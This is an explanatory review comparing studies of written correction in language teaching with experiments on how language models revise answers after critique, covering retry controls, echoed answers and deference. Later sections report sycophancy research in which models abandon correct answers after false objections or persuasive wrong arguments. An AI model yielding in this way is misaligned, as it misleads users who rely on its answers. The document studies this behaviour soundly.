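This is a difference in differences. The first subtraction removes each group's starting level, and the second removes whatever improvement the control group made without corrections.

In an invented example with 25 students in each group, the corrected students go from 20 errors per 100 words to 14, and the controls go from 20 to 17. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 6 in both groups, so the corrected group improves by one standard deviation and the control group by half of one. Multiplying the difference by the small-sample factor, about 0.97, gives a dint of 0.48. Looking only at the corrected group would have doubled the apparent effect.

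The method assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the feedback, which is doubtful when they start far apart, as Karim's groups did. The unit is the spread of students' changes, not the spread of their ability, so a modest improvement looks large if everybody improves by about the same amount. Many papers don't report this spread. When they had nothing better, Brown and colleagues estimated it by assuming a correlation of 0.6 between a student's two scores.

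The average effect was 0.71 on immediate tests and 0.46, 0.56 and 0.47 after short, medium and long delays. All four were clearly above zero. These averages don't show how quickly learners forget, because each came from a different set of studies and only twelve studies had a long delay. But they make it hard to argue that written correction never affects later writing.

In the same data, the study by Truscott and Hsu has a dint of −0.08 with a standard error of 0.34, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.59. The nearly identical group averages are therefore compatible with a true effect as large as the typical one in the field, and also with considerable harm. The experiment shows clearly that gains in revision can appear without gains in a new text, but it is much weaker evidence that correction has no effect.

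Averages of this kind also depend on which studies they include. Truscott notes in *The effectiveness of error correction* that overall effects in 18 meta-analytic reviews of correction ranged from −0.155, in his own review, to 1.16, in one by Russell and Spada. Most of the studies in Russell and Spada's review dealt with spoken feedback. Truscott argues that a meta-analysis with a loosely defined question will mislead. This is a fair criticism, and it applies equally to the reviews that support his position.

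A more recent synthesis, *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (Scherer, Graham and Busse, 2026), combined 33 studies of secondary and university students who got feedback from software ranging from grammar checkers to generative AI. The effect on surface features such as grammar and spelling was 0.31 at the post-test and −0.02 at follow-up. The effect on structure, content and coherence was also 0.31 at the post-test, but rose to 0.54 at follow-up.

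One plausible explanation is that a student can accept a suggested comma without thinking, while reorganising an argument takes some understanding of what was wrong with it. The review doesn't test this, and the difference could also come from which studies included a follow-up. The fading surface gains fit poorly with the longer-lasting accuracy gains in Brown and colleagues' data, although Scherer and colleagues covered a different mix of students, including some writing in their first language. They also report that little of the learning transferred to new writing tasks, so even the lasting gains may be narrow.

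### Why the results differ

The experiments in the table differ in several ways at once. The last row describes a study by Bitchener and Knoch that Van Beuningen reviews. It used focused correction, which targets only one or a few kinds of error.

| Study | Correction | Times given | When students wrote new texts | Corrected students ahead on new texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truscott and Hsu | Underlining | Once | One week later | No |
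| Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken | Direct or coded, all errors | Once | One and four weeks later | Yes |
| Karim | Direct, underlined, or underlined with hints, all errors | Three times | In the following weeks and after a two-week gap | No, for non-grammatical errors |
| Bitchener and Knoch | Focused | Once | Over ten months | Yes |

Feedback that gives more information tends to work better. In Brown and colleagues' analysis, direct correction had an average effect of 0.72 with an explanation of the rule and 0.45 without one. This ranking is not firm, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and marking only the location of errors had an average effect of 0.53. It still makes sense that underlining did little in Truscott and Hsu's experiment, where students had to supply every correct form themselves.

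The kind of error matters partly because it determines what a student has to learn. Studies that corrected only articles had an average effect of 0.58, while those that corrected a mixture of errors averaged 0.30. A student can apply one rule about "a" and "the" many times in every text, but knowing how to spell "bicycle" helps only if the next story uses the word. This may partly explain why Karim's students showed no transfer.

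The number of correction sessions explains little of the difference between studies' results. Karim gave three and found no transfer, while Bitchener and Knoch gave one and found an advantage that lasted ten months. The number of corrections per kind of error is probably a better measure of how much correction a student receives. A student who makes 25 errors of many kinds gets one or two corrections on each kind, whereas a student in a focused study might get ten on articles. In Brown and colleagues' data, focused correction had an average effect of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for correction of all errors. However, Ellis and colleagues compared the two directly and found no difference in accuracy gains, even though they acknowledged that the focused group had received more feedback on articles.

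Xu pointed out that in focused studies, students who have just been corrected only on articles may guess what is being tested and take extra care with articles during the test. Their scores would then reflect that extra care. Bruton thought that some of the tasks in these studies were closer to grammar exercises than to writing.

The length of the delay can change which method appears more effective. In another experiment by Bitchener and Knoch, direct and indirect correction worked equally well after one week, but after ten weeks only the direct groups were still ahead. The Dutch pupils showed roughly the reverse, gaining more from indirect correction at the later test.

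Long, a leading theorist of second-language interaction, thought that short-term change on an immediate post-test may be the most valid measure of whether feedback works, although the argument above seems to favor the longest possible delay. Mackey (2006) reports his view in *From Introspections, Brain Scans, and Memory Tests* and calls it potentially controversial. Long was writing about feedback in conversation, but there is good reason to take his view seriously for writing too, because students attend other lessons, read and talk to people in the weeks before a delayed test. The uncorrected students may pick up the same form elsewhere and close the gap, even if the correction taught it to the others sooner. Or the corrected students may start to notice the form everywhere, so that their later score reflects both the correction and the reading they did afterward.

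An immediate post-test is closer to the feedback but does not measure how long the effect lasts. It is still a separate test, which Long explicitly distinguished from the learner's response during the interaction, so the argument does not support counting a revised text as evidence of learning.

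## What models do with a critique in their next draft

In most experiments on critique, a language model answers, receives feedback, and answers again with both its earlier answer and the feedback in the context. These experiments can show whether the model repairs its answer, but not whether it retains anything from the critique afterward. Even the repairs are less dependable than a polished second draft suggests.

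### Independent attempts and attempts with feedback

A model that retries a failed task may succeed by luck, since each attempt is a new sample. *SEQ@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures that help to separate luck from the use of feedback. Pass@K is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent attempts, each given only the task. Seq@K is the share that it solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. On each retry, the context normally contains the task, every earlier attempt and the feedback on each one. Both measures need a way to recognise a correct answer, such as software tests or a second model with a list of requirements.

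For a single task, let p be the model's chance of success in one attempt at the bare task. Let q₂ be its chance on the second attempt, after one failure and the feedback on it, and so on up to q_K. Then the chance of solving the task within K attempts is

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Seq@K = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_K)

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its tasks. If feedback changes nothing, every q equals p and the two measures agree.

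Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task. If it makes five independent attempts, it has a 67 percent chance of solving the task at least once. If feedback raises its chance on each later attempt to 50 percent, that figure rises to 95 percent. Somebody who compared only the success rates after one attempt and after five would credit the feedback with 75 percentage points, although it added only 28 to what five attempts would achieve without it.

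Yen and colleagues ran this comparison on seven sets of tasks with 16 models. On CLBench DKR, a model has to apply specialist instructions and passes only if it meets every requirement on a grading list. In one task, the model has to review a podcast package under 18 requirements. With five independent attempts, the best models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.2, solved about 14 percent of the 28 tasks. With feedback, the best model was Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 50 percent, up from 7 percent in independent attempts. GPT-5.2 rose from 14 to 29 percent.

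The critics in these runs could see the grading list. Yen and colleagues showed that this matters a great deal. They took the requirements that a first attempt failed and counted how many the best later attempt met, pooling results from five models (Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.6 Max).

| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements that the best later attempt met |
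|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques from a critic without the grading list | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques from a critic with the grading list | 73.8% |

When the critic didn't know the requirements, revising from its critiques worked no better than starting over. The improvement on this benchmark therefore came from information the model lacked, and critique itself added little. A user who knows exactly what they want is in a similar position to the critic who had the list of requirements, but a user who only senses that something is off may do no better by giving feedback than by asking for a new answer.

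Programming tasks gave a different result, because some models could work out for themselves why their code had failed. On HumanEval Pro, a set of Python problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36 percent in five independent attempts and 62 percent when it was told only that each attempt had failed. Qwen3 Coder Flash solved 33 percent in both conditions. When given details of the failed tests, Sonnet 4.6 solved 98 percent and Qwen3 Coder Flash solved 46 percent. The details included expected outputs from the same tests that decided whether the code passed, so some of this success may come from seeing part of the answer.

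A model's gain from extra attempts is also a poor predictor of its gain from feedback. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation between the two gains was −0.08, although the uncertainty range was wide, from −0.47 to 0.31.

### Surface changes and changes of meaning

Scores like these record whether a revision passed, but not what the model changed. *Analyzing Revision* (Faigley and Witte, 1981), a study of human writers, draws a useful distinction between surface changes, which neither add nor remove information, and changes that affect a text's meaning.

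Suppose a model writes this in an election summary:

*Turnout rose by 10 percent, from 40 percent to 50 percent. The share of postal votes rose by 5 percent, from 20 percent to 25 percent. Turnout fell only in Northside, where the polling station had moved.*

The user objects that the summary gives percentages where it should give percentage points, and the model revises it:

*Turnout increased by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50%. The share of postal votes climbed by 5 percent, from 20% to 25%. Northside was the only district where turnout fell.*

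| Change | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "rose" becomes "increased", and "40 percent" becomes "40%" | Surface | The sentence says the same thing |
| "10 percent" becomes "10 percentage points" | Meaning | The model repairs the error |
| "rose by 5 percent" becomes "climbed by 5 percent" | Surface | The same error remains in new words |
| The remark about the polling station disappears | Meaning | The summary loses a correct fact that nobody criticised |

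The revision changes every sentence but fixes only one of the two errors, and that fix took two words. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how much was fixed. Changing the meaning doesn't necessarily improve the draft either, as the lost polling station shows. To judge the revision, a reader has to check each change against the critique and also check the parts the critique didn't mention.

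### How revisions fail

The simplest failure is to submit the same answer again. In Yen and colleagues' programming tests, 48 percent of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, as were 6 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did this.

A mistake in the benchmark makes the difference clear in one task. The tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, but the task never mentioned that name, so a model could realistically learn it only from the feedback. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function on the second attempt and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its code unchanged twice. On the fourth attempt it correctly identified the mismatch in names, which it called a copy-paste error, but still kept the old name. On the fifth it went back to its original code.

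Other revisions change something that nobody had criticised. In another test, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs with instructions to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the feedback pointed out that the model had answered instead of declining. Each of the next four versions still argued that painting remains relevant and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. Simply counting changes in meaning would have made these revisions look substantial, because a new recommendation counts as one.

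DeepSeek V4 Pro's revisions were even more superficial. It refused a request, as the task required, but gave the wrong reason, then reworded the refusal four times without changing the reason. The critic, GPT-5.2, was writing probing questions in that run instead of instructions, so the indirect critique may partly explain the failure.

To estimate how common these failures are, Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions by a mix of models. It labeled 22 percent as satisfying none of the outstanding requests, 34 percent as satisfying some, and 44 percent as satisfying all. A second Claude model gave the same label 80 percent of the time. Both annotators came from the same developer as some of the models tested, but the researchers hid which model had written each revision.

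A revision can do everything the feedback asks and still fail, because the model may break a requirement it had already met. GPT-5.2's first attempt at reviewing the podcast package failed four requirements. Its fourth attempt failed only one, which concerned damaging generalisations about groups of people. The fifth attempt fixed that but rewrote passages the model was instructed to escalate, and so failed a requirement that the previous two attempts had met. On the same task, Opus 4.7 also broke requirements it had met earlier, but it passed on its fourth attempt. Some of these changes in results may come from the grader, which the researchers found to be more lenient about one requirement in later rounds.

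### Levelling off below the target

To test how well models use feedback, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* to rule out failures caused by vague or wrong critiques. The feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. It explained what was wrong without giving the final answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The model being tested could then revise up to ten times.

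The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), and five-digit multiplication, once in ordinary arithmetic and once under the rules of base 16.

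Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below a target. Jiang and colleagues define this target as the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received. The best models stayed 15 to 25 percent below it on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA (both presumably percentage points). No model got above 20 percent on base-16 multiplication, but both Claude models came close to a perfect score on ordinary multiplication.

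The size of these gaps depends on how high the target is. The first version of the paper describes the target in words and refers readers to an analysis of the problems that remained unsolved, but that analysis gives no explicit formula. It sorts the failures into those where the model did not use clear and accurate feedback, those where the feedback was poor, and a small remainder. The target seems to count only the first group as solvable. On that reading, if a model solved 80 of 100 problems and 13 of the other 20 were in the first group, its target would be 93 percent.

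OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the problems that the two Claude models left unsolved on four of the tasks, and attributed between 63 and 100 percent of them to unused feedback. Human annotators agreed with it on 96 percent of a sample. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "feedback resistance", which describes the outcome and shouldn't suggest that the model has a motive. The 100 percent figures come from few problems, since AIME 2024 has only 30.

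The researchers then looked for causes:

- **Familiar subjects.** They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often Llama 3.3 had met the people and things in PopQA questions during training, and found no consistent relationship with accuracy.
- **Long problems.** The number of reasoning steps that a problem required had little to do with whether a model went on failing it.
- **Difficult questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone could not explain the failures.
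- **Repeated answers.** More random sampling barely helped Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They did better when the researchers drew 25 answers and discarded any that had already proved wrong, but they still fell short of the target.

Discarding old answers is partly a search by elimination, so it would raise scores even if the model made no better use of the feedback. Oddly, the models rarely eliminated answers on their own. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong.

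In its first version, *FEEDBACK FRICTION* measured confidence by the average probability of the words in a model's first answer and found that it did not predict later success. The abstract of the conference version reports that confidence does predict which answers stay wrong. That version uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. A model that keeps giving the same answer in different words therefore counts as confident, even if it gives each wording a low probability. The later result does more to explain the repeated answers, but it is still a correlation.

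Newer models can get much closer to full marks on some tasks. In tests by Yen and colleagues, seven models, including Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved 93 to 100 percent of 30 instruction-following tasks within five attempts when given feedback on which requirements they had failed. No model got past 50 percent on CLBench DKR in five attempts, although Opus 4.7 was still improving on the fifth. These tests didn't use the tasks from *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, so they can't show how far the plateaus on those tasks have risen.

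### Keeping, accepting and reasoning onward

A single accuracy score can't distinguish a model that ignores a correction from one that applies it and breaks something else. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separated these cases using logic puzzles in which clues determine facts such as who lives in which house and what they drink. Each puzzle is a grid with one correct value per cell, so the researchers could compare successive answers cell by cell. After each answer, a program listed up to four wrong cells with their correct values.

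They calculated three measures for each revision:

- The **correctness-preserving ratio (CPR)** is the share of correct cells that stay correct.
- The **feedback acceptance ratio (FAR)** is the share of cells named in the feedback that the model corrects.
- The **correction through reasoning ratio (CTRR)** is the share of wrong cells not named in the feedback that the model also corrects.

For example, a model might fill in a 20-cell grid with 12 cells correct and 8 wrong, then receive feedback that names four of the wrong ones. In its next answer, it keeps 11 of the 12 correct cells (CPR 0.92), fixes three of the four named cells (FAR 0.75), and fixes one of the other four wrong cells (CTRR 0.25). The total number of correct cells rises from 12 to 15, but that total doesn't show the new error or the correction that the model didn't apply.

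In this experiment, FAR is close to a measure of copying because the feedback contains the answer, so CTRR is more informative.

Choi and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B over ten turns. The models remained good at reproducing what was already right, with CPR staying above 0.9 and rising over time for Gemma and Llama. They took up fewer of the corrections as the conversation went on, and FAR fell most sharply between the fifth and ninth turns. Eventually they worked out almost nothing beyond the corrections, and CTRR dropped below 0.1.

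Some of this decline could come from selection, because the cells still wrong after eight rounds are likely to be the difficult ones. To check this, Choi and colleagues generated each answer again with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the context. Comparing the two answers at the same turn keeps the difficulty constant. The full history helped all three models preserve correct cells but reduced CTRR for Gemma and Llama. Its effect on FAR varied by model, so conversation length alone can't explain why the models took up fewer corrections.

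Larger open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, showed the same rise in CPR and fall in CTRR over five turns, but their FAR dropped less. Choi and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude or GPT.

Discarding history can make an application perform worse on some tasks. When Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14 percentage points on a medical benchmark and 6 on CLBench DKR, while it barely changed on instruction-following and programming tasks. A summary that removes an old error the model would have copied can also remove a sentence the model needed to keep.

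Choi and colleagues propose instead to edit the faulty passage directly, delete the text that depends on it, and let the model continue from there. In their automated tests, GPT-5-mini made the edits. After nine rounds on GPQA, Gemma-3-4B had solved 53 percent of the questions this way, compared with 27 percent when it received the same feedback as messages. But it also reached 52 percent when the researchers sent it the edited passage in a message and left the whole history in place, so most of Gemma's gain on this task came from having another model apply the correction. The cleaner context seems to have made the difference on difficult mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-7B improved from 86 to 93 percent when it continued from the edited text but gained nothing from receiving the edited passage in a message.

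### When the failed attempt stays in view

When a model receives a critique, the work being criticised is usually still in its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examines how this affects very small models that use software tools. When such a model makes a faulty call, for instance by leaving out a required argument, the surrounding program adds the call and an error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. The error message is a mechanical form of critique, since it identifies what went wrong.

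Gumaan measured the effect with what he calls corrective gain. If a is the failed call, C is the context before it, and e is the error message, then

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, e)

A positive G means that the record of the failure makes the model less likely to write the failed call again. G was negative on average for all six models, so the record made them more likely to repeat the call. Averaged over the models, the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of 2.8. The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters and came from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families.

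The most likely continuation was an exact copy of the failed call in none of the cases before the failure and in an average of 19 percent after it. The rate after the failure was 43 percent for the smallest SmolLM2 model but zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, although the failed call had become more probable for them too.

The increase in the call's probability could come from having its text available to copy, from the meaning of the error message, or from both. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with the neutral phrase "Call recorded." The change in probability with the neutral phrase measures the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the further change with the real error message measures the effect of marking the call as a failure.

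For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the presence of the failed call in the transcript raised the call's log-probability by 9.9 through copying alone, and marking it as a failure raised it by another 4.0. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83 percent of the rise. Gumaan tested three of the models on program repair. For SmolLM2-360M, the error message lowered the log-probability as intended, but only by 0.7, while copying raised it by 71. So a small model may get some information from the message and still repeat the call.

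This explains why neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls clearly changed the probability of repetition. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed most of the call's effect on repetition.

Gumaan also had Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 tasks on its own, always choosing the most probable next token. With the normal transcript, 31 percent of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting the failed attempt raised this to 80 percent, because deletion restores the context that produced the error and, without random sampling, the model then writes the same thing again. A program that blocked the exact text of earlier failures cut repetition to 8 percent, but the model didn't solve any more tasks.

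The effect was weaker in the larger models within a family, and Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen3 Coder Flash's unchanged resubmissions look similar but may have another cause, because Yen and colleagues didn't separate copying from the effect of the feedback. Sonnet 4.6 also had its failed code in the context but never resubmitted it unchanged, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily repeat a failed attempt that is in its context.

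## Whether the critique caused the improvement

A better answer after a critique does not prove that the critique caused the improvement. The model may have succeeded because it got a second try, because the critique contained the answer, or because it changes its answer after any objection and this one happened to be right. The grader may also have scored the new answer higher even though it was no better. Testing these explanations requires a separate control for each.

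### A second try

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people can easily mistake this regression for a programme's effect without an equivalent comparison group.

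Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of getting each of 100 questions wrong each time it is asked. It fails about 50 of them. An experimenter criticises each of those 50 answers and asks the questions again. Even if the critiques have no effect, about 25 of the new answers will be right, and the experimenter can report that critique fixed half the errors. If the experimenter also asked the other 50 questions again, about 25 of those new answers would be wrong, and overall accuracy would stay at about 50 percent.

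Real questions differ in difficulty. If pᵢ is the model's chance of getting question i right on any attempt, the share of first failures that an independent retry fixes is

R = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

For example, on a test of 100 questions, a model might always get 40 right, never get 20 right, and get the other 40 right half the time. It fails 40 questions in the first round, 20 of them through bad luck. A retry fixes 10 of the 40, so R is 25 percent, and accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent without any critique. It rises only because the experimenter knew which answers were wrong and retried only those.

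The remedy is a control group that gets no critique, like the pupils who edited their own texts in Van Beuningen and colleagues' experiment. The model gets the same draft and a request to improve it, but no information about what is wrong. Unlike in the independent attempts of Pass@K, the model can reread its draft and may find the error on its own. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that revision without outside feedback beat the first answer on every benchmark tested when results were pooled across models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found instead that such revision behaves like generating a new answer. Either way, researchers should credit a critique only with the improvement beyond what the model achieves by revising without it.

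Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran this control on 2,000 faulty answers. They took OpenAI o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, such as programming problems, maths questions and logic puzzles, and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each. One version swapped a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and one reversed a logical condition. In the paper's example of a missing detail, a command that deletes inactive accounts becomes one that deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short, casual feedback like a user might type on a phone.

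A strong model (again Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback that explained the fix and once without feedback. The prompt without feedback still included an instruction to look for gaps and inaccuracies, which made it a demanding control. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, after filtering out feedback about personal preference, such as a user's later request that a pasta recipe be vegan.

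| Model and type of feedback | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted faults | 95.6% | 86.3% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted faults | 77.9% | 42.7% | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real user feedback | 89% | 70% | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B, real user feedback | 53% | 26% | 27 |

The paper is inconsistent about the small model's results on planted faults. Its text gives the figures above, but its tables give 80.8 and 49.2 percent, a difference of 31.6 points.

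The strong model could have fixed 86 percent of the planted faults without feedback. Feedback still cut the share of faults left in place by about two thirds, from 13.7 to 4.4 percent. The model gained more from real users' feedback than from feedback on planted faults, possibly because real users can supply information the model lacks, whereas a planted fault contradicts information it already has.

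A second try can account for much of the gain in small models too. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths and reasoning questions. After a wrong answer, each model saw the correct answer and wrote itself a hint that was not supposed to reveal that answer. With the hint, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average. When the researchers replaced the hint with a statement that the previous answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 2.45 points. The two averages don't cover exactly the same tests, but they suggest that more than half of the gain did not depend on the hints.

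A control can also show that feedback affected one aspect of a revision but not another. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026), GPT-4o revised proposals in response to several kinds of feedback, while in control runs it received only a request to write an improved version. One kind of feedback made the ideas move further between versions than the request alone did, but none made them change direction more.

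The control text should also be about as long as the critique. Gumaan found that part of the apparent effect of an error message's content came from its length. Replacing a short neutral message with a neutral one as long as the error message reduced the estimated effect on log-probability from 2.84 to 2.43.

### Echo

If a critique contains the answer, the model can produce a correct revision by repeating it. To measure how much this matters, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested three kinds of feedback on the same planted faults, each revealing a different amount of the answer. For example, if an answer imported the wrong programming library, the feedback could name the right library, question the import, or just say "wrong".

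| Feedback | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the solution | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Naming the problem produced about 70 percent of the strong model's full gain, but only about half of the small model's. The rest came from supplying the solution. The small model therefore relied more on being given the answer, though it still had to put that answer in the right place.

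The two middle rows come from smaller samples of 400 faults each, and the appendix gives somewhat different figures for the strong model. In the appendix figures, a bare "wrong" lowered the model's rate of fixing swapped causes and effects from 84.8 to 79.6 percent. A bare "wrong" may help a little on average, but the evidence for that is weak.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) made a cleaner separation using short factual questions, dividing each follow-up message into a speech act, such as asking again or objecting, and a payload, an answer the message may contain. Qwen2.5-7B initially answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then tested different follow-ups to those same first answers.

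| Follow-up message | Wrong answers repaired, out of 81 | Right answers lost, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects without offering another answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The supplied answer did nearly all the work, and adding an objection to the correct answer repaired only eight more errors. An objection without an answer repaired 12 errors but lost 71 correct answers, which cut accuracy from about 60 to 30 percent. An experimenter who had objected only to wrong answers would have seen the 12 repairs and missed all the damage. (Most of the losses after a correct answer seem to be scoring errors, because the first answer was already right under a looser check.)

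Of the 81 wrong answers, asking repeatedly up to the fifth turn fixed two, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. Stating the correct answer at the third turn fixed 75 to 95 percent, depending on the phrasing. These results don't rule out that a second try can succeed by chance, because Tran had the models always choose the most probable next token, which leaves almost no random variation between tries.

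Tran also checked whether the model was only echoing the words in the message. When the message used an alternative wording of the correct answer, the model still repaired 77 percent of the 69 errors tested this way, and only about half of the repaired answers copied that wording exactly. If a user suggests "the Big Apple" and the model replies "New York City", the model has connected the phrase to something it knows rather than just copying it. But the user still supplied the answer, so the repair doesn't show that the model could have found it after being told only what was wrong.

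Tests with retrieved evidence gave a similar result. Tran used a keyword search to find sentences about each question and inserted one into the conversation. Across four models, the best sentence that contained the answer repaired 67 to 76 percent of persistent errors, while the best one that lacked it repaired 2 to 12 percent. When Tran showed sentences without the answer to models that had been answering correctly, 22 to 70 percent of those answers became wrong.

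These experiments mostly tested small models on questions that depend on recall. If a model doesn't know who painted a picture, a precise description of its mistake may not help much. But it can rework a maths problem or a program, and on those tasks Don-Yehiya and colleagues found gains from feedback that only identified the mistake.

Many experimenters filter the answer out of critiques to stop the model from simply echoing it. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan rejected hints that contained the answer, gave the model up to three attempts to write a better one, and masked the answer if it still appeared. They acknowledge that subtler leaks may have remained. A filter for "12" will not catch "one more than 11", and in a true-or-false question the word "incorrect" reveals the answer. In their retry condition, two of the models gained about 11 points on yes-or-no questions about sport, but most models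 gained no more than about 1 point on grade-school maths.

### Deference

A model that changes its answer whenever someone objects will repair many errors, provided that people object only to errors. To detect this, an experimenter has to give the model invalid critiques as well as valid ones. A valid critique objects to something that is actually wrong, and an invalid one objects to something that is right. Discrimination is the difference between the rates at which the model changes its answer:

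D = P(change | valid critique) − P(change | invalid critique)

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, and a critic then objects to every answer. Model A changes its answer after 90 percent of the valid objections and 80 percent of the invalid ones. Model B does so after 60 percent of the valid objections and 10 percent of the invalid ones. For simplicity, assume that every change to a wrong answer corrects it.

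| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Errors repaired, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Right answers lost, out of 80 | 64 | 8 |
| Right answers at the end, out of 100 | 34 | 84 |
| Right answers if the critic had objected only to errors | 98 | 92 |

The last row shows how a test that criticises only wrong answers can rank the models in the wrong order. The opposite test, which counts only the right answers a model gives up, favours models that resist all criticism. *Are You Sure?* (2023) pointed out that a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the paper's own measure of the damage done by challenges. Such a model has a discrimination of zero, as does one that always changes its answer.

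Models may accept misleading objections more readily than helpful ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) showed models the answers of several peers, with a group of peers who disagreed as the baseline. Harmful changes increased much more when the peers were all wrong than beneficial changes did when the peers were all right. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, if models in the baseline condition had already corrected most of the errors they could.

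The wording of the objection also matters. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models with messages that asserted the opposite answer and messages that challenged the model's answer without offering an alternative. The models' rankings under the two kinds of message were almost unrelated, so a single figure for how often a model changes its answer can mislead. Huang and Zhang also ran each exchange with the user's line deleted to measure how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

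#### Arguments and earlier reasoning

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested how Qwen3.5-27B responded to correct and incorrect suggestions on multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. After the model's first answer, Ni added a note saying that another participant favoured a particular option, sometimes with an argument for it. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the false arguments to be as persuasive as possible and the true ones to explain the correct answer. The model saw the note either without its earlier answer or with its full reasoning and answer in the context.

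| What happened to the first answer | Earlier reasoning in context? | No note | Bare note | Note with an argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost after false notes | No | 5.2% | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Right answers lost after false notes | Yes | 2.1% | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected after true notes | No | 21.4% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected after true notes | Yes | 8.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |

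When the model could see its reasoning, it almost completely stopped giving up right answers in response to notes that gave no argument, but it also stopped accepting most of the true ones. Arguments could still change its answers, for better or worse. The reasoning protected right answers about equally well when it was presented as another participant's solution, so the protection mostly did not depend on the model seeing the text as its own.

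The result suggests that a user who wants to correct an answer given earlier in a conversation should explain what is wrong with it, since a bare assertion may have little effect even when it is true. After allowing for changes that happened without a note, Ni estimated that the visible reasoning reduced corrections from bare notes by 40 points, but the size of this effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of 15 to 64. The reduction was not reliable for notes with true arguments.

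Ni keeps the rates for right and wrong first answers separate because they come from different sets of questions. Subtracting one rate from the other would be misleading, as the results without notes show. With no earlier reasoning in view and no note, the model corrected 21.4 percent of its wrong answers and lost 5.2 percent of its right ones. The difference is an apparent discrimination of 16 points, even though there was nothing to discriminate between. Wrong answers to difficult questions are often unstable, which is another case of regression to the mean. A fair estimate of discrimination therefore first subtracts the corresponding rate of change without a critique from each rate.

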